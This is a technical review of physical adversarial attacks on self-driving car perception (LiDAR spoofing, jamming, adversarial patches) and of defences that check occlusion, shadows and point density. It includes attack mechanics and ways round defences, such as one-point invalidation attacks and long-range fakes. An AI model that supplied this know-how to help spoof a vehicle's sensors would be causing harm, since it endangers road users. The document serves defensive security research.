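# Learned and hand-crafted defences for LiDAR and camera perception

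## Sensors, attacks and the choices a defence makes

Self-driving vehicles detect nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians with an object detector, a neural network that turns raw sensor measurements into a list of labelled boxes. The rest of the software uses this list to decide whether to brake, steer or wait. An attacker can corrupt the list without touching the vehicle. A laser aimed at a sensor can add false measurements or remove real ones, and a printed pattern can make a camera-based network misread the road. Some researchers defend against these attacks with hand-written tests, many based on how light interacts with solid objects, while others train neural networks to do the checking.

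### From laser pulses to boxes

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by firing a short infrared pulse in a known direction and timing the reflection, which a photodiode picks up. The light travels out and back, so the distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses the Velodyne VLP-16 in its experiments, which has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and spins them around an upright axis. The sensor fires a pulse every 2.304 microseconds and keeps its receiver open for about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for an echo from roughly 100 metres. Each scan produces a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates and the strength of the reflection.

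A LiDAR pulse stops at the first solid surface, so a car hides what is behind it and leaves a region without points, called a shadow. The beams also spread apart with distance, so a near object collects many more points than a far one. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports that in KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes recorded in Karlsruhe, the average car had 2,040 points at 5 to 10 metres and 208 at 20 to 25 metres, while the average pedestrian had 455 and 62. Properties like these, which genuine objects have because of the physics of sensing, are called physical invariants. They need careful interpretation, because a nearby car half hidden behind another also has few points.

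Cao and colleagues describe how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, turns LiDAR points into boxes around obstacles. The software first discards points that lie off the road. It sorts the remaining points within 60 metres into a 512 by 512 grid seen from above, and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as the count of points and the greatest height. A neural network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. Ordinary code keeps the cells that score above 0.5, joins them into clusters, drops the weak clusters and draws a box around each remaining one. Finally, a tracker links the boxes from one scan to the next.

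Other detectors divide space differently. PointPillars groups the points into vertical columns, while PointRCNN works on individual points. Camera detectors start from a regular grid of pixels. Kim and Kaur (2024) point out in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that engineers first designed convolutional networks for this kind of input. A single image records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. Whatever the sensor, the detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software keeps only boxes that score above a threshold. An attacker can therefore succeed by moving a score across that threshold, without producing anything that a person would take for a car.

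### Injection, removal and patches

An injection attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. The attacker points a photodiode and a laser at a passing vehicle. The photodiode detects a pulse from the LiDAR, a circuit adds a chosen delay, and the laser sends back a false echo. The delay sets the distance of the false point. Because the LiDAR fires in a fixed sequence, the attacker can also time an echo to match an upcoming pulse, which can place a point closer to the vehicle than the attack device is.

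The point budget, the number of false points an attacker can inject in one scan, has grown quickly. Cao and colleagues produced about 100 in 2019, of which some 60 were reliable. A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) reached 200 in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, and many defence experiments took that as the attacker's limit. That limit is now out of date. *ATLAS*, a benchmark of simulated attacks on LiDAR detectors (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), cites 4,200 points for a newer laser system and 16,000 for one that uses electromagnetic interference. A genuine car at 5 to 10 metres returns fewer than 4,200 points, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) judge in *SoK*, their survey of sensor attacks, that faking an object closer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

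A removal attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes one method, which fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does. This saturates the receiver and produces several false returns for nearly every genuine pulse, so the points become close to random noise. A refined version fires only while the sensor sweeps across the target. The ATLAS benchmark uses removal rates from hardware tests, which range from 100% of the points in a 20-degree sector to 90% in a 60-degree sector. Other removal attacks shift or add only a few points so that the network misses the object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) ranks hiding a real object as more dangerous than injecting a fake one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

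The usual attack on cameras is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern designed to make the network err. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial examples in general as changes too slight for a person to notice. A patch is plainly visible, but it can work from many angles and on many backgrounds. An early example, mentioned in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), was a sticker that pushed an image classifier towards a chosen wrong label wherever the sticker appeared in the picture. Patches can also hide things from a detector. The research project *SecureNN* designed a T-shirt that hid its wearer from YOLOv2, now an old detector, in 74% of digital trials and 57% of physical ones.

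Fooling the detector causes an accident only if the error gets past the tracker and then changes what the vehicle does. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives typical settings for a tracker that runs at 30 frames a second. The tracker starts a track after six consecutive detections and deletes one after 60 misses. A ghost object therefore has to be detected for about a fifth of a second before it is tracked as an obstacle, whereas a car that is already tracked has to go undetected for two seconds before it is dropped. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it is acceptable for a defence against injection to delete a genuine object occasionally. The argument is weaker for an object that has just come into view, because the tracker is not yet following it.

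### Three ways to fake a car

Xiao and colleagues tested defences against three injection attacks, which differ in how they make a small number of points pass for a car.

Adv-LiDAR, the attack of Cao and colleagues, optimises the points. Its designers had first tried injecting without regard to the network. They replayed recorded traces, moved them to 100 different angles and generated 100 random shapes, and Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these trials. They then wrote the task as an optimisation problem:

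minimise L(x ⊕ t′; M), with t′ limited to what the hardware can produce

Here x stands for the features of the true scene, t′ for those of the false points, ⊕ for merging the two, and M for Apollo's network. The loss L falls as the network comes closer to reporting the fake obstacle. The optimiser can turn the false points around the sensor, move them nearer or farther, and change their height. On its own, the optimiser succeeded about 30% of the time because it kept getting stuck in poor solutions. Starting it from many sampled positions raised the success rate to around 75%. The attacker must know the network's internals, and the result does not carry over to other networks. Sun and colleagues took 20 optimised traces that fooled a later version of Apollo, and none of them worked on PointPillars or PointRCNN.

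Sun and colleagues investigated why detectors accept 60 points as a nearby car, which normally returns about 2,000. Real cars return few points when they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. The team took the points from 100 partly hidden cars in KITTI and moved them to 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle carrying the LiDAR, with nothing in between. All three detectors tested still reported every car, and the confidence score changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of cases. Moving cars from more than 30 metres away gave similar results. The resulting attack copies such points to fake a nearby car. It requires no knowledge of the detector, and with more than 60 points it succeeded over 80% of the time on all three. However, a real car 6 metres away with nothing in front of it cannot return so few points.

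Yang and colleagues use a solid object instead of a laser. According to Xiao and colleagues, the attacker computes a small shape that the detector classifies as a car with an oversized bounding box, then 3D-prints it, so the sensor receives real echoes. In their comparison of three attacks, Xiao and colleagues used the computed points instead of a printed object. They also replaced Adv-LiDAR, which is tied to Apollo, with a variant that scatters points in a zone and adjusts them to raise the detector's confidence. Their results therefore apply to adaptations of two of the three attacks.

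### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the number of attacks that fool the system divided by the number of attempts. When a defence is running, researchers count the fakes that remain after it has deleted the objects it flagged. Papers define success differently, so comparing their rates requires caution. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector reported a vehicle at the target position with a score above its default threshold. The ATLAS benchmark also measures how well two boxes match, by dividing the space they share by the total space they cover. An injection succeeds only if this ratio reaches 0.7 between the phantom and some predicted box, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box reaches 0.7 with the real object. This strict threshold makes injection look harder and removal look easier, since a badly placed box around a real car counts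 as a miss.

Average precision summarises how well a detector does its ordinary job. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. In the version that Xiao and colleagues use, the score takes the eleven recall levels r = 0, 0.1, …, 1, finds the best precision p available at each level or above it, and averages them:

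AP = (1/11) Σ max p(r′), where r′ ≥ r

This score is a useful measure of how much a defence reduces performance in normal driving, but a poor measure of security. In the ATLAS tests, MSF-8f, a detector that combines eight successive scans, scored 74.4 on clean data and 74.1 under the strongest injection of stationary phantoms, even though 54% of the phantoms got through.

The false alarm rate is the share of genuine objects that a defence wrongly flags. Hau and colleagues found 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes, or about five per scene. If a defence flagged 5% of genuine objects, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one object in more than a fifth of such scenes. Stricter thresholds stop more attacks but also raise more false alarms, so a low attack success rate is little evidence of a good defence unless the false alarm rate is also known.

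### What a defence measures, who sets the boundary, and with which data

It is common to sort defences into "rule-based" and "learned". The labels run together three choices that a designer can make separately.

One choice is which quantity to test. Statistical outlier removal, a general-purpose filter, computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that distance lies more than 1.1 standard deviations from the mean. The calculation does not account for how light travels, and a compact clump of false points can pass. CARLO, the defence of Sun and colleagues, tests a physical property instead, by checking whether laser light seems to have passed through a reported car.

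Designers also choose whether to write by hand the rule that separates genuine from fake, or to train a network to learn it from examples. In a hand-crafted rule, a person picks the quantity to test and the form of the test, though the threshold may still come from data.

The last choice is what data to use, and this is where the labels "hand-crafted" and "learned" are most misleading. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds for CARLO, a hand-crafted rule, by comparing genuine cars with 600 simulated fakes. Xiao and colleagues trained their local objectness predictor, a network that scores small parts of each reported object, on genuine scenes alone.

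| | A person sets the boundary | Training sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical oddity** | Statistical outlier removal; needs no attack data | Detector retrained on scenes with injected fakes; needs attack data |
| **Physical property** | CARLO; thresholds fitted to genuine cars and simulated fakes | Local objectness predictor; fitted to genuine scenes only |

Defences in the same cell can need different kinds of training data. The final stage of Shadow-Catcher, a classifier trained on labelled shadows of ghost and genuine objects, shares a cell with the local objectness predictor but, unlike it, needs examples of attacks.

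The retrained detector is in the top row because training does not guarantee that a network learns the physics. Sun and colleagues generated 100 fake cars of 60 points each, inserted two into every training scene and retrained two detectors. The attack success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Average precision on the hardest genuine cars, many of them partly hidden, also dropped by more than 10%. The networks had apparently learned that few points mean no car, regardless of whether something was blocking the view. A hundred fakes is a small training set, and a larger one might have worked better.

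Work from 2026 suggests that ordinary training can make detectors more vulnerable to injection. Zhang and colleagues compared nine newer detectors and found that those with better scores on clean data tended to resist removal better but injection worse. They attribute the weakness against injection to a standard training step that pastes labelled objects from one scene into another to give the network more examples. The pasted cars can break the rules of occlusion, and the network learns to accept them as genuine. The evidence for this cause is indirect. When the team added a memory of earlier measurements to one detector, injections succeeded more often in five of six settings, which they took to mean that accumulated errors were not the whole explanation. Training the same detectors with and without the pasted objects would be a more direct test.

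Computer security had a similar debate over how to detect network intrusions. Some analysts wrote signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, while others trained classifiers on labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic. Signatures miss attacks that nobody has recorded, and classifiers can miss attacks that look unlike their training examples. A third approach, anomaly detection, learns a profile of benign activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it can catch new attacks but also flags harmless novelty. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, described anomaly detection as a popular research strategy and asked why so few operators used it on live networks. A model of real objects, trained on genuine scenes, has the same strength and weakness as anomaly detection. However, a solid car always blocks the light behind it, while normal network traffic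 can change from one year to the next, so the object model has a more stable definition of normal to learn.

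## Rules written from occlusion and shadows in LiDAR scans

In 2020, Sun and colleagues moved the points of partly hidden and distant cars to just ahead of the vehicle, and all three detectors they tested still reported the cars with almost unchanged confidence. One of the partly hidden cars had only 38 points across 4.92 degrees of the horizontal view, but a fully visible car that close spans about 15 degrees. The detectors evidently did not check whether anything in the scene could explain the missing points.

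### Why detectors ignore what is in the way

Sun and colleagues give a separate explanation for each group of cars. For a partly hidden car, a detector has to draw a full-sized box even when only one corner is visible, so training rewards the network for inferring whole cars from fragments. The object hiding the rest of the car usually stands some distance in front of it, while convolutional layers respond most strongly to points that lie close together. The network can therefore learn to recognise a car from a fragment without learning that something must be hiding the rest.

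For distant cars, the likely cause is that designers make detectors insensitive to position so that they recognise a car wherever it is. The input features of Apollo 5.0 leave out location, and PointRCNN measures coordinates from the centre of each candidate box. A thin scatter of points therefore gives much the same result at 6 metres as at 40.

Adding a view from the sensor's position did not fix this. In that view, a hidden car and the object hiding it lie side by side, which should make the connection between them easier to learn. The team rebuilt two detectors, MV3D and MVF, that combine this front view with the usual view from above or in 3D. Attacks succeeded about as often as on the original PointPillars. Average precision fell only slightly when the team blanked out the front-view features, so the networks apparently made little use of the information in them. The team also attacked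 half-trained versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN, and the attack worked better as average precision rose.

The way detectors store a scan adds to the problem. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) point out that every LiDAR return shows both that a surface exists at some point and that the path to it is empty. A list of coordinates keeps only the surface. They recovered the empty paths by tracing each laser pulse through a 3D grid and marking every cell as free, occupied or unknown. Adding this map as an extra input made the PointPillars detector more accurate on nuScenes, a large driving dataset. They did not study attacks, so the result does not show that the extra input would stop a detector from reporting a fake car.

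The work of Hu and colleagues also helps explain why engineers keep pasting objects from one training scene into another, a practice that researchers later linked to injection attacks. Pasting raised the average precision of PointPillars by 9.1 points on the classes of object added. It also produced impossible scenes, such as a trailer in full view behind a wall. Hu's team proposed either deleting the pasted points that the wall would hide or cutting a hole in the wall.

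Newer detectors still have a milder form of the weakness. In the 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, phantoms of 100 to 200 points fooled nine detectors in 7% to 23% of attempts. The 2020 attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with over 60 points, but the two results are not directly comparable because the newer phantoms were mostly farther away, where a sparse car is less unusual, and counted as successes only if the detector's box fitted closely. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the successful phantoms had a confidence score above 0.7, so a stricter confidence threshold would still leave many of them.

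### CARLO: how much laser light passes through a car

CARLO, short for occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection, leaves the detector unchanged and checks each box the detector reports. If a box contains a real car, most of the laser pulses aimed at it stop at the car's near side. If it contains 60 false points, nearly all the other pulses pass through and hit the road or a building behind. Sun and colleagues measure this with a precise but slow method and a faster, rougher one.

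The precise measure is the free-space ratio:

f = free cells inside the box / all cells inside the box

CARLO first selects the pulses whose directions cross the box, which together form a viewing cone with its tip at the sensor. It divides the cone into cubes 0.25 metres on a side and marks them all as blocked. It then follows each pulse from the sensor to the point where it landed and marks every cube along the way as free. The share of the box's cubes that are free, f, is low for a real car because pulses stop at the bodywork. It is also low for a partly hidden car, because the object in front keeps the pulses out. For a fake car, f is high because pulses cross most of the box. Tracing the pulses takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle on a desktop processor, which is comparable to a detector's running time.

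The fast measure is the laser-penetration ratio, which only requires counting points:

g = points behind the box / all points in the viewing cone

The denominator includes points in front of, inside and behind the box. Suppose 2,100 pulses fall within the cone and each returns one point. A real car stops 2,000 of them, and the other 100 pass through corners of the box that the car does not fill.

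| Object in the box | Points in front | Points inside | Points behind | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, clear view | 0 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Real car, mostly hidden | 1,500 | 500 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Fake car of 60 points | 0 | 60 | 2,040 | 0.97 |
| Fake car of 200 points | 0 | 200 | 1,900 | 0.90 |

The mostly hidden car has the same g as the fully visible one, because the points on the obstacle in front count towards the total. A rule that only counted points inside the box would give the hidden car 500 and could wrongly flag it as fake. In the last row, an attacker gains little from a budget of 200 points, because 1,900 pulses still pass through the supposed car.

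The fast measure is less reliable when the detector's box is slightly wrong. With exact boxes, genuine and fake cars had clearly separate values of g. When Sun and colleagues allowed for typical errors in the boxes, the two ranges overlapped, because points from the ground entered the count. The values of f remained separate even with these errors. CARLO therefore settles the clear cases with g and computes f only for the rest:

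1. If g < a′ − ε, keep the object.
2. If g > b′ + ε, delete it.
3. Otherwise compute f. Keep the object if f < (a + b)/2 and delete it if not.

Here a′ is the lowest g among fakes, b′ is the highest g among genuine cars, and ε is a safety margin. The values a and b are the corresponding limits for f. CARLO takes 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average. Since counting takes about 5 milliseconds and tracing about 100, only around one box in 30 seems to need tracing.

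The genuine cars used to find these limits came from KITTI's training scenes. Sun and colleagues made the 600 simulated fakes by casting virtual laser pulses at a 3D model of a car, varying its pose and how much of it was hidden. CARLO depends only weakly on this attack data, because the highest f among genuine cars already shows where a cut-off could go. The fakes show how much higher it could be set.

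The team evaluated CARLO with 100 traces from real cars in KITTI and 100 new ones from the same simulator, placed 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. With the full budget of 200 points, the attack success rate fell from more than 95% to below 9.5% on all three detectors. Across all budgets, it averaged about 5.5%. For most of the fakes that CARLO missed, the detector had drawn a poorly fitting box, which shifted f and g towards the values of real cars. The success rate of Adv-LiDAR, which optimises its points against Apollo, fell from above 95% to below 5%. Its optimiser tends to lift the points slightly, which leaves them isolated and easier for CARLO to detect.

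CARLO's precision was at least 99.5%, so at most one in 200 of the objects it deleted as fake was genuine. Sun and colleagues checked these mistakes by hand and found that all were vehicles at least 40 metres away. Unlike a false alarm rate, precision depends on how many fakes the test contains, and this test put fakes into every scene. On an ordinary road, where attacks are rare, genuine cars would make up a much larger share of the objects CARLO deletes.

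CARLO nevertheless slightly improved normal detection, raising the average precision of PointPillars on cars of moderate difficulty from 76.87 to 78.60. Some of the objects it deleted were the detector's own errors, including a flower bed labelled as a vehicle.

These results apply to fakes close to the vehicle. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) independently reconstructed CARLO and confirmed them at that range, but found almost no protection against fakes 30 metres away. In KITTI, the average car at 25 to 30 metres returns only 117 points, so an attacker with 200 points can fill a car's whole outline.

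### Shadow-Catcher: the ground behind an object

Hau and colleagues' defence, Shadow-Catcher, uses a narrower test. It checks whether the LiDAR received echoes from the ground directly behind a reported object. To see how dependable shadows are, they first marked them by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of the 607 objects (98.3%). Most of the exceptions stood directly in front of other objects, so it was unclear which object had cast the shadow.

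Shadow-Catcher first works out where the shadow should lie. Seen from above, it draws lines from the sensor through the four ground corners of the box, and the two outermost lines become the sides of the shadow. Similar triangles give its length:

l = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance from the sensor to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. If the sensor is 2 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres tall with its far side 10 metres away casts a shadow of 10 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 30 metres. If the object is as tall as the sensor, the formula divides by zero, and the shadow extends to the end of the LiDAR's range.

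The team tried several ways to set the height of the region and got the best results with a layer 0.2 metres thick. A thin layer excludes overhanging branches, road signs and most of any taller object farther back. A LiDAR should record little in this layer besides the ground, and a real object should block the laser from reaching the ground there.

Stray points do occur in genuine shadows, often near the edges, because the box is usually somewhat larger than the object. Shadow-Catcher therefore gives each point a weight that depends on its position. Let u be the point's distance from the front of the shadow as a fraction of the shadow's length, and v its distance from the centre line as a fraction of the way to the nearer side. The weights are:

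w_start = 0.5^(u/α)  and  w_mid = 0.5^(v/α)

The parameter α controls how quickly the weights fall. The smallest possible weight in either direction is w_min = 0.5^(1/α). For T points in the shadow, the anomaly score is:

score = [Σ(w_start × w_mid) − T × w_min²] / [T × (1 − w_min²)]

Shadow-Catcher scores a shadow by the average weight of the points in it, rescaled so that a point in a far corner scores 0 and a point at the front centre scores 1. It treats the shadow as genuine if the score is below 0.2.

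Because of the division by T, the score depends on where the points lie and not on how many there are. If a shadow contains a single point at its front centre, u and v are both 0, so both weights are 1 and the score is (1 − w_min²) / (1 − w_min²) = 1, whatever the value of α. With α = 0.5, a shadow filled evenly with ground echoes from front to back and from side to side scores about 0.25, so it looks less suspicious than the shadow with one badly placed point.

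If Shadow-Catcher deleted every object with a score above 0.2, an attacker could make a real car disappear by placing one false point behind it. Hau and colleagues call this an invalidation attack and added a second stage to distinguish it from a true ghost. This stage groups nearby points with a standard clustering method, using a radius of 0.2 metres and a minimum of six points. It then gives a trained classifier the number of clusters in the shadow and the average number of points per cluster. A single point cannot form a cluster, so the classifier can identify the object as real and its shadow as tampered with.

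The two numbers separate genuine shadows from ghost shadows well. No clusters appeared in 86.2% of 2,202 genuine shadows, compared with 4.4% of 543 ghost shadows. The team trained six types of classifier on labelled examples and chose a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between the two groups. It was right about 96% of the time. That figure probably overstates the second stage's accuracy, because it includes many clean shadows that the anomaly score would already have accepted. The genuine objects that reach the classifier have points in their shadows and are harder to judge.

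For the main evaluation, the team injected fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, using 200 scenes for each type. The shadow score alone reached an accuracy of 0.94, catching 94% of the fakes with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. With about five objects per scene, that is roughly one false alarm every three scenes before any correction by the classifier.

The test was easier than real driving because the boxes came from KITTI's human labels rather than a detector, and because the team chose the layer height and threshold on the same scenes it used to report results. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* reports weaker performance without these advantages.

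Shadow-Catcher works out to about 10 metres. In the LiDAR's usual mode, which keeps only the strongest echo, each false point replaces the genuine echo that its pulse would have returned from farther back. A fake made of 200 points therefore removes up to 200 points from the scene behind it. Between 5 and 10 metres, a patch of ground 2 metres square returns about 859 points, so most of them remain visible through the fake. Between 15 and 20 metres, the same patch returns only 196, so a fake can produce a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues set the limit at 10 metres to be cautious, and they expect a LiDAR with finer resolution to extend it if attackers do not improve as quickly. However, attackers can now inject far more than 200 points.

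The team also describes Shadow-Catcher as 2.17 times faster than earlier work. The figure comes from comparing a slow case for a fake car, 46.6 milliseconds, with the 100 milliseconds CARLO needs for its free-space step. CARLO rarely takes that step, and its overall average is 8.5 milliseconds. Shadow-Catcher averages 4.4 milliseconds for a genuine car and about 20 milliseconds for a fake one. The teams used different computers, so neither defence has a clear speed advantage.

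### Pedestrians and cyclists

Sun and colleagues tested CARLO only on cars, though they expected the method to extend to other objects. Hau and colleagues argue that it does not. Pedestrians and cyclists make up more than 30% of the objects on the road in KITTI. Pedestrians return 206 points on average and cyclists return 174, so an attacker who can spoof 200 points can copy many of them almost completely.

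To test the argument, the team built its own version of CARLO and applied it to pedestrians. It compared the penetration ratio g of genuine pedestrians with that of 200 fakes placed 6 metres ahead, and the ratios overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. Few pulses cross a pedestrian's narrow bounding box, so a handful of stray points can change the ratio considerably.

The free-space ratio, meant to settle the doubtful cases, did no better. The team took 60 pedestrians from KITTI, moved them to 6 metres ahead, and made a second copy of each with only 60 points. The Point-GNN detector classified all the thinned copies as pedestrians. The values of f for the full and thinned versions overlapped, and most were 0. One reason is the size of the cells, which are 0.25 metres a side. A car-sized box holds about 600 of them, but a pedestrian-sized box holds only about 50. Smaller cells might help, but the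 team did not try them, and tracing pulses through them would take longer.

This is good evidence that CARLO, as published, does not protect against fake pedestrians. The same reasoning about small boxes suggests that it does not protect against fake cyclists either, but no separate experiment tested this. Shadow-Catcher avoids the problem because it examines the ground behind an object, which extends well beyond the object. It separated genuine objects from fakes about equally well for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

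### What a written test gets right and where it strains

Both defences use a rule that a person can state in a sentence and check against a scan. If CARLO deletes a car, an engineer can look at the points behind the box and see why. Failures are also easier to diagnose. Sun and colleagues traced the surviving fakes to poorly fitting boxes, and Hau and colleagues traced missed ghosts to patches of road where the LiDAR had recorded nothing.

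Both defences also have few parameters to set. CARLO needs a cell size and three cut-offs. Shadow-Catcher needs a layer height, a decay rate and a threshold, plus the settings of its small classifier. Neither requires changing the detector, so a manufacturer could add either one to an existing system.

Partly hidden objects are harder to classify with hand-written rules. Xiao and colleagues plotted distance against point density for 1,000 real cars and 1,000 fakes. Density fell steadily with distance for most real cars, while the fakes could be both close and sparse. But some real cars were also close and sparse because other vehicles partly hid them, so they overlapped with the fakes on the chart. They concluded that a fixed rule separates real cars from fakes poorly.

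Their objection is strongest against a rule that uses only distance and density. CARLO also counts the points in front of the box, so the hidden car in the example above kept a g of 0.05. But CARLO still depends on the detector's box, which is more likely to reach too far for a hidden car than for a visible one, because the detector has to estimate how far the hidden car extends. Suppose the box around that car reaches into open space and includes another 500 pulses that pass beside it. The ratio g then rises from 100/2,100 to 600/2,600, or 0.23, although the car is real.

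Clutter behind an object causes most of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms. When a larger object stands behind a smaller one, some of the larger object's points fall inside the smaller one's expected shadow. Pedestrians seem especially prone to this problem. In the hand-marked scenes, 4 of 45 pedestrians had no identifiable shadow, compared with 5 of 444 cars, though the pedestrian sample is small. Hau and colleagues consider these mistakes relatively harmless because the vehicle will still detect the object behind and react to it. That is reasonable if a person is standing against a parked van, but less so if the van is several metres behind them, because the vehicle might then plan to stop too late.

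Both rules also check only the boxes that a detector has reported, so they cannot recover an object it missed. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) describes a later method that reverses the test by looking for shadows with no reported object in front of them. An object that fools the detector still blocks laser pulses, and the gap this leaves in the scan can reveal it.

An engineer could handle hidden cars and background clutter by adding exceptions to the rules, such as ignoring points that belong to another detected object. But each exception would need its own threshold and could give an attacker something new to imitate. Xiao and colleagues instead trained a network on genuine scenes so that it could learn how distance, density and occlusion are related.

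## A network that learns how real objects appear to a LiDAR

Xiao and colleagues call their network a local objectness predictor. Objectness is the likelihood that something is part of a real object, and the predictor estimates it for small pieces of a scene instead of whole cars. Like CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, it checks the boxes of an unmodified detector, but it learns the boundary between real and fake from genuine scenes. The design is based on two observations about fake cars, and the team ran a pilot study of each.

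### Comparing fakes piece by piece

An injection attack succeeds when the detector is confident enough in the whole box, so an attacker has no reason to make every part of the fake convincing. Xiao and colleagues therefore expected fakes to differ from real cars more in their individual parts than overall.

They took one real car from KITTI's training scenes and 1,000 fakes made with the three injection attacks, and turned them all to face the same way. To compare two sets of points, they used the chamfer distance. For every point in one set, this measure finds the nearest point in the other set, and it averages these gaps in both directions. They then cut each fake into vertical columns, called pillars, and calculated two numbers:

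global difference = D(R, F)

local difference = average of D(R, F_j) over all pillars j

Here D is the chamfer distance, R is the real car, F is the whole fake and F_j is the part of the fake inside pillar j. The local difference was larger than the global one for only 55.7% of the fakes. When the team averaged only the half of the pillars that differed most, the share rose to 87.4%. A second distance measure, based on several nearest neighbours, gave almost the same results.

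This is weak evidence. Selecting the worst half of the pillars automatically raises the local difference. A piece of a car also differs from a whole car even when both are real, because most of the whole car has no counterpart in the piece. The team repeated the study with other real cars as the reference, but did not report a control in which real cars replaced the fakes. Without it, the study cannot show that the pieces of a fake are stranger than the pieces of a real car. The idea may still be right, but tests of the finished predictor are a better way to judge it.

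### How quickly a car thins out with distance

The other pilot study compared distance and point density for 1,000 real cars and 1,000 fakes. Density fell with distance only for the real cars. Xiao and colleagues define density as the number of points inside an object's box divided by the box's volume.

The team describes the density of real cars as approximately inversely proportional to distance, which would mean half as many points at twice the distance. Geometry predicts a steeper fall. If neighbouring laser pulses are separated by a horizontal angle Δθ and a vertical angle Δφ, then at distance d they land about d × Δθ apart sideways and d × Δφ apart vertically. A surface of area A that faces the sensor therefore returns about this many points:

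N ≈ A / (d² × Δθ × Δφ)

The volume of the box does not change with distance, so density should also fall with the square of distance. Hau and colleagues published average counts for cars in KITTI that can be used to check this. The last two columns below start from the count at 5 to 10 metres and use the middle of each distance range.

| Distance | Average points per car | Predicted by 1/d | Predicted by 1/d² |
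|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 2,040 | 2,040 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 1,224 | 734 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 874 | 375 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 680 | 227 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 556 | 152 |

An inverse-square law fits the point counts much better than 1/d. At 25 to 30 metres the count is even lower than the inverse-square law predicts, perhaps because other objects hide distant cars more often. "Inversely proportional" is therefore best read loosely, as meaning that density falls with distance. The difference would matter in a hand-written rule, though not to a network that learns the curve from data. A rule that flagged every car with less than half the points predicted by 1/d would have a cut-off of 278 points at 25 to 30 metres, and would flag the average real car at that distance.

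The curve also depends on the sensor. Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, recorded a car moving slowly away from a parked research vehicle and counted the points in the car's box. Their LiDAR had 128 beams, 104 of them packed into a band of about 10 degrees near the horizon. The measured curve had a distinct bend at 13 metres. A simulated LiDAR with the same number of beams, spaced evenly, returned far too many points at close range and showed no bend. Its counts were wrong by 73% on average, compared with 29% for a simulation that used the real beam angles. The comparison used only one recording per set-up, but it shows that two sensors with the same number of beams can produce quite different curves.

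The number of points an object returns also depends on its type. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a set of test recordings from roadside sensors, a bicycle about 20 metres away returned roughly as many points as a car at 40 metres. A sparse group of points at 20 metres may therefore be suspicious as part of a car but normal as part of a bicycle.

Point density helps expose fake objects only while attackers cannot match the density of real ones. Sun and colleagues estimated in 2020 that software could not reliably tell a fake car from a real one if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points, and said that the vehicle should then brake. Xiao and colleagues noted in the slides for their 2023 conference talk that newer equipment could already forge up to 2,500 points.

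### Why a cut-off on density fails

Even with the correct curve and a weak attacker, some real cars look like fakes on a chart of distance against density. A car 7.5 metres away normally returns about 2,000 points, but only about 200 if another vehicle hides 90% of it. An attacker who can inject 200 points can create a fake car at the same distance with the same density. Any cut-off that catches the fake, whether straight or curved, also deletes the real car. Xiao and colleagues add that sensor noise and imperfect attack equipment blur the boundary further.

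Looking at parts separately provides some of the missing information. Suppose a car's box covers 12 pillars, each one metre square. A fully visible car with 2,040 points averages 170 per pillar, although most of the points will be on the side facing the sensor. If only a rear corner is visible, the remaining 200 points might fall almost entirely in two pillars, with about 100 in each. A fake that spreads 200 points over the whole outline has only about 17 per pillar, so the density within each pillar can help distinguish it from the partly hidden car even though the totals are the same.

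However, an attacker who copies the points of a partly hidden car also copies this pattern. To recognise that fake, the network needs some sign of whether anything blocked the laser from reaching the other ten pillars.

### Labels without attack examples

To train the predictor, Xiao and colleagues divide the space around the sensor into pillars one metre wide, one metre deep and as tall as the scene. Each training example consists of the points in one pillar and a label. The label is 1 if the pillar overlaps the box of any real object when seen from above, and 0 if it does not. Even a square centimetre of overlap with a car's box is enough for a label of 1.

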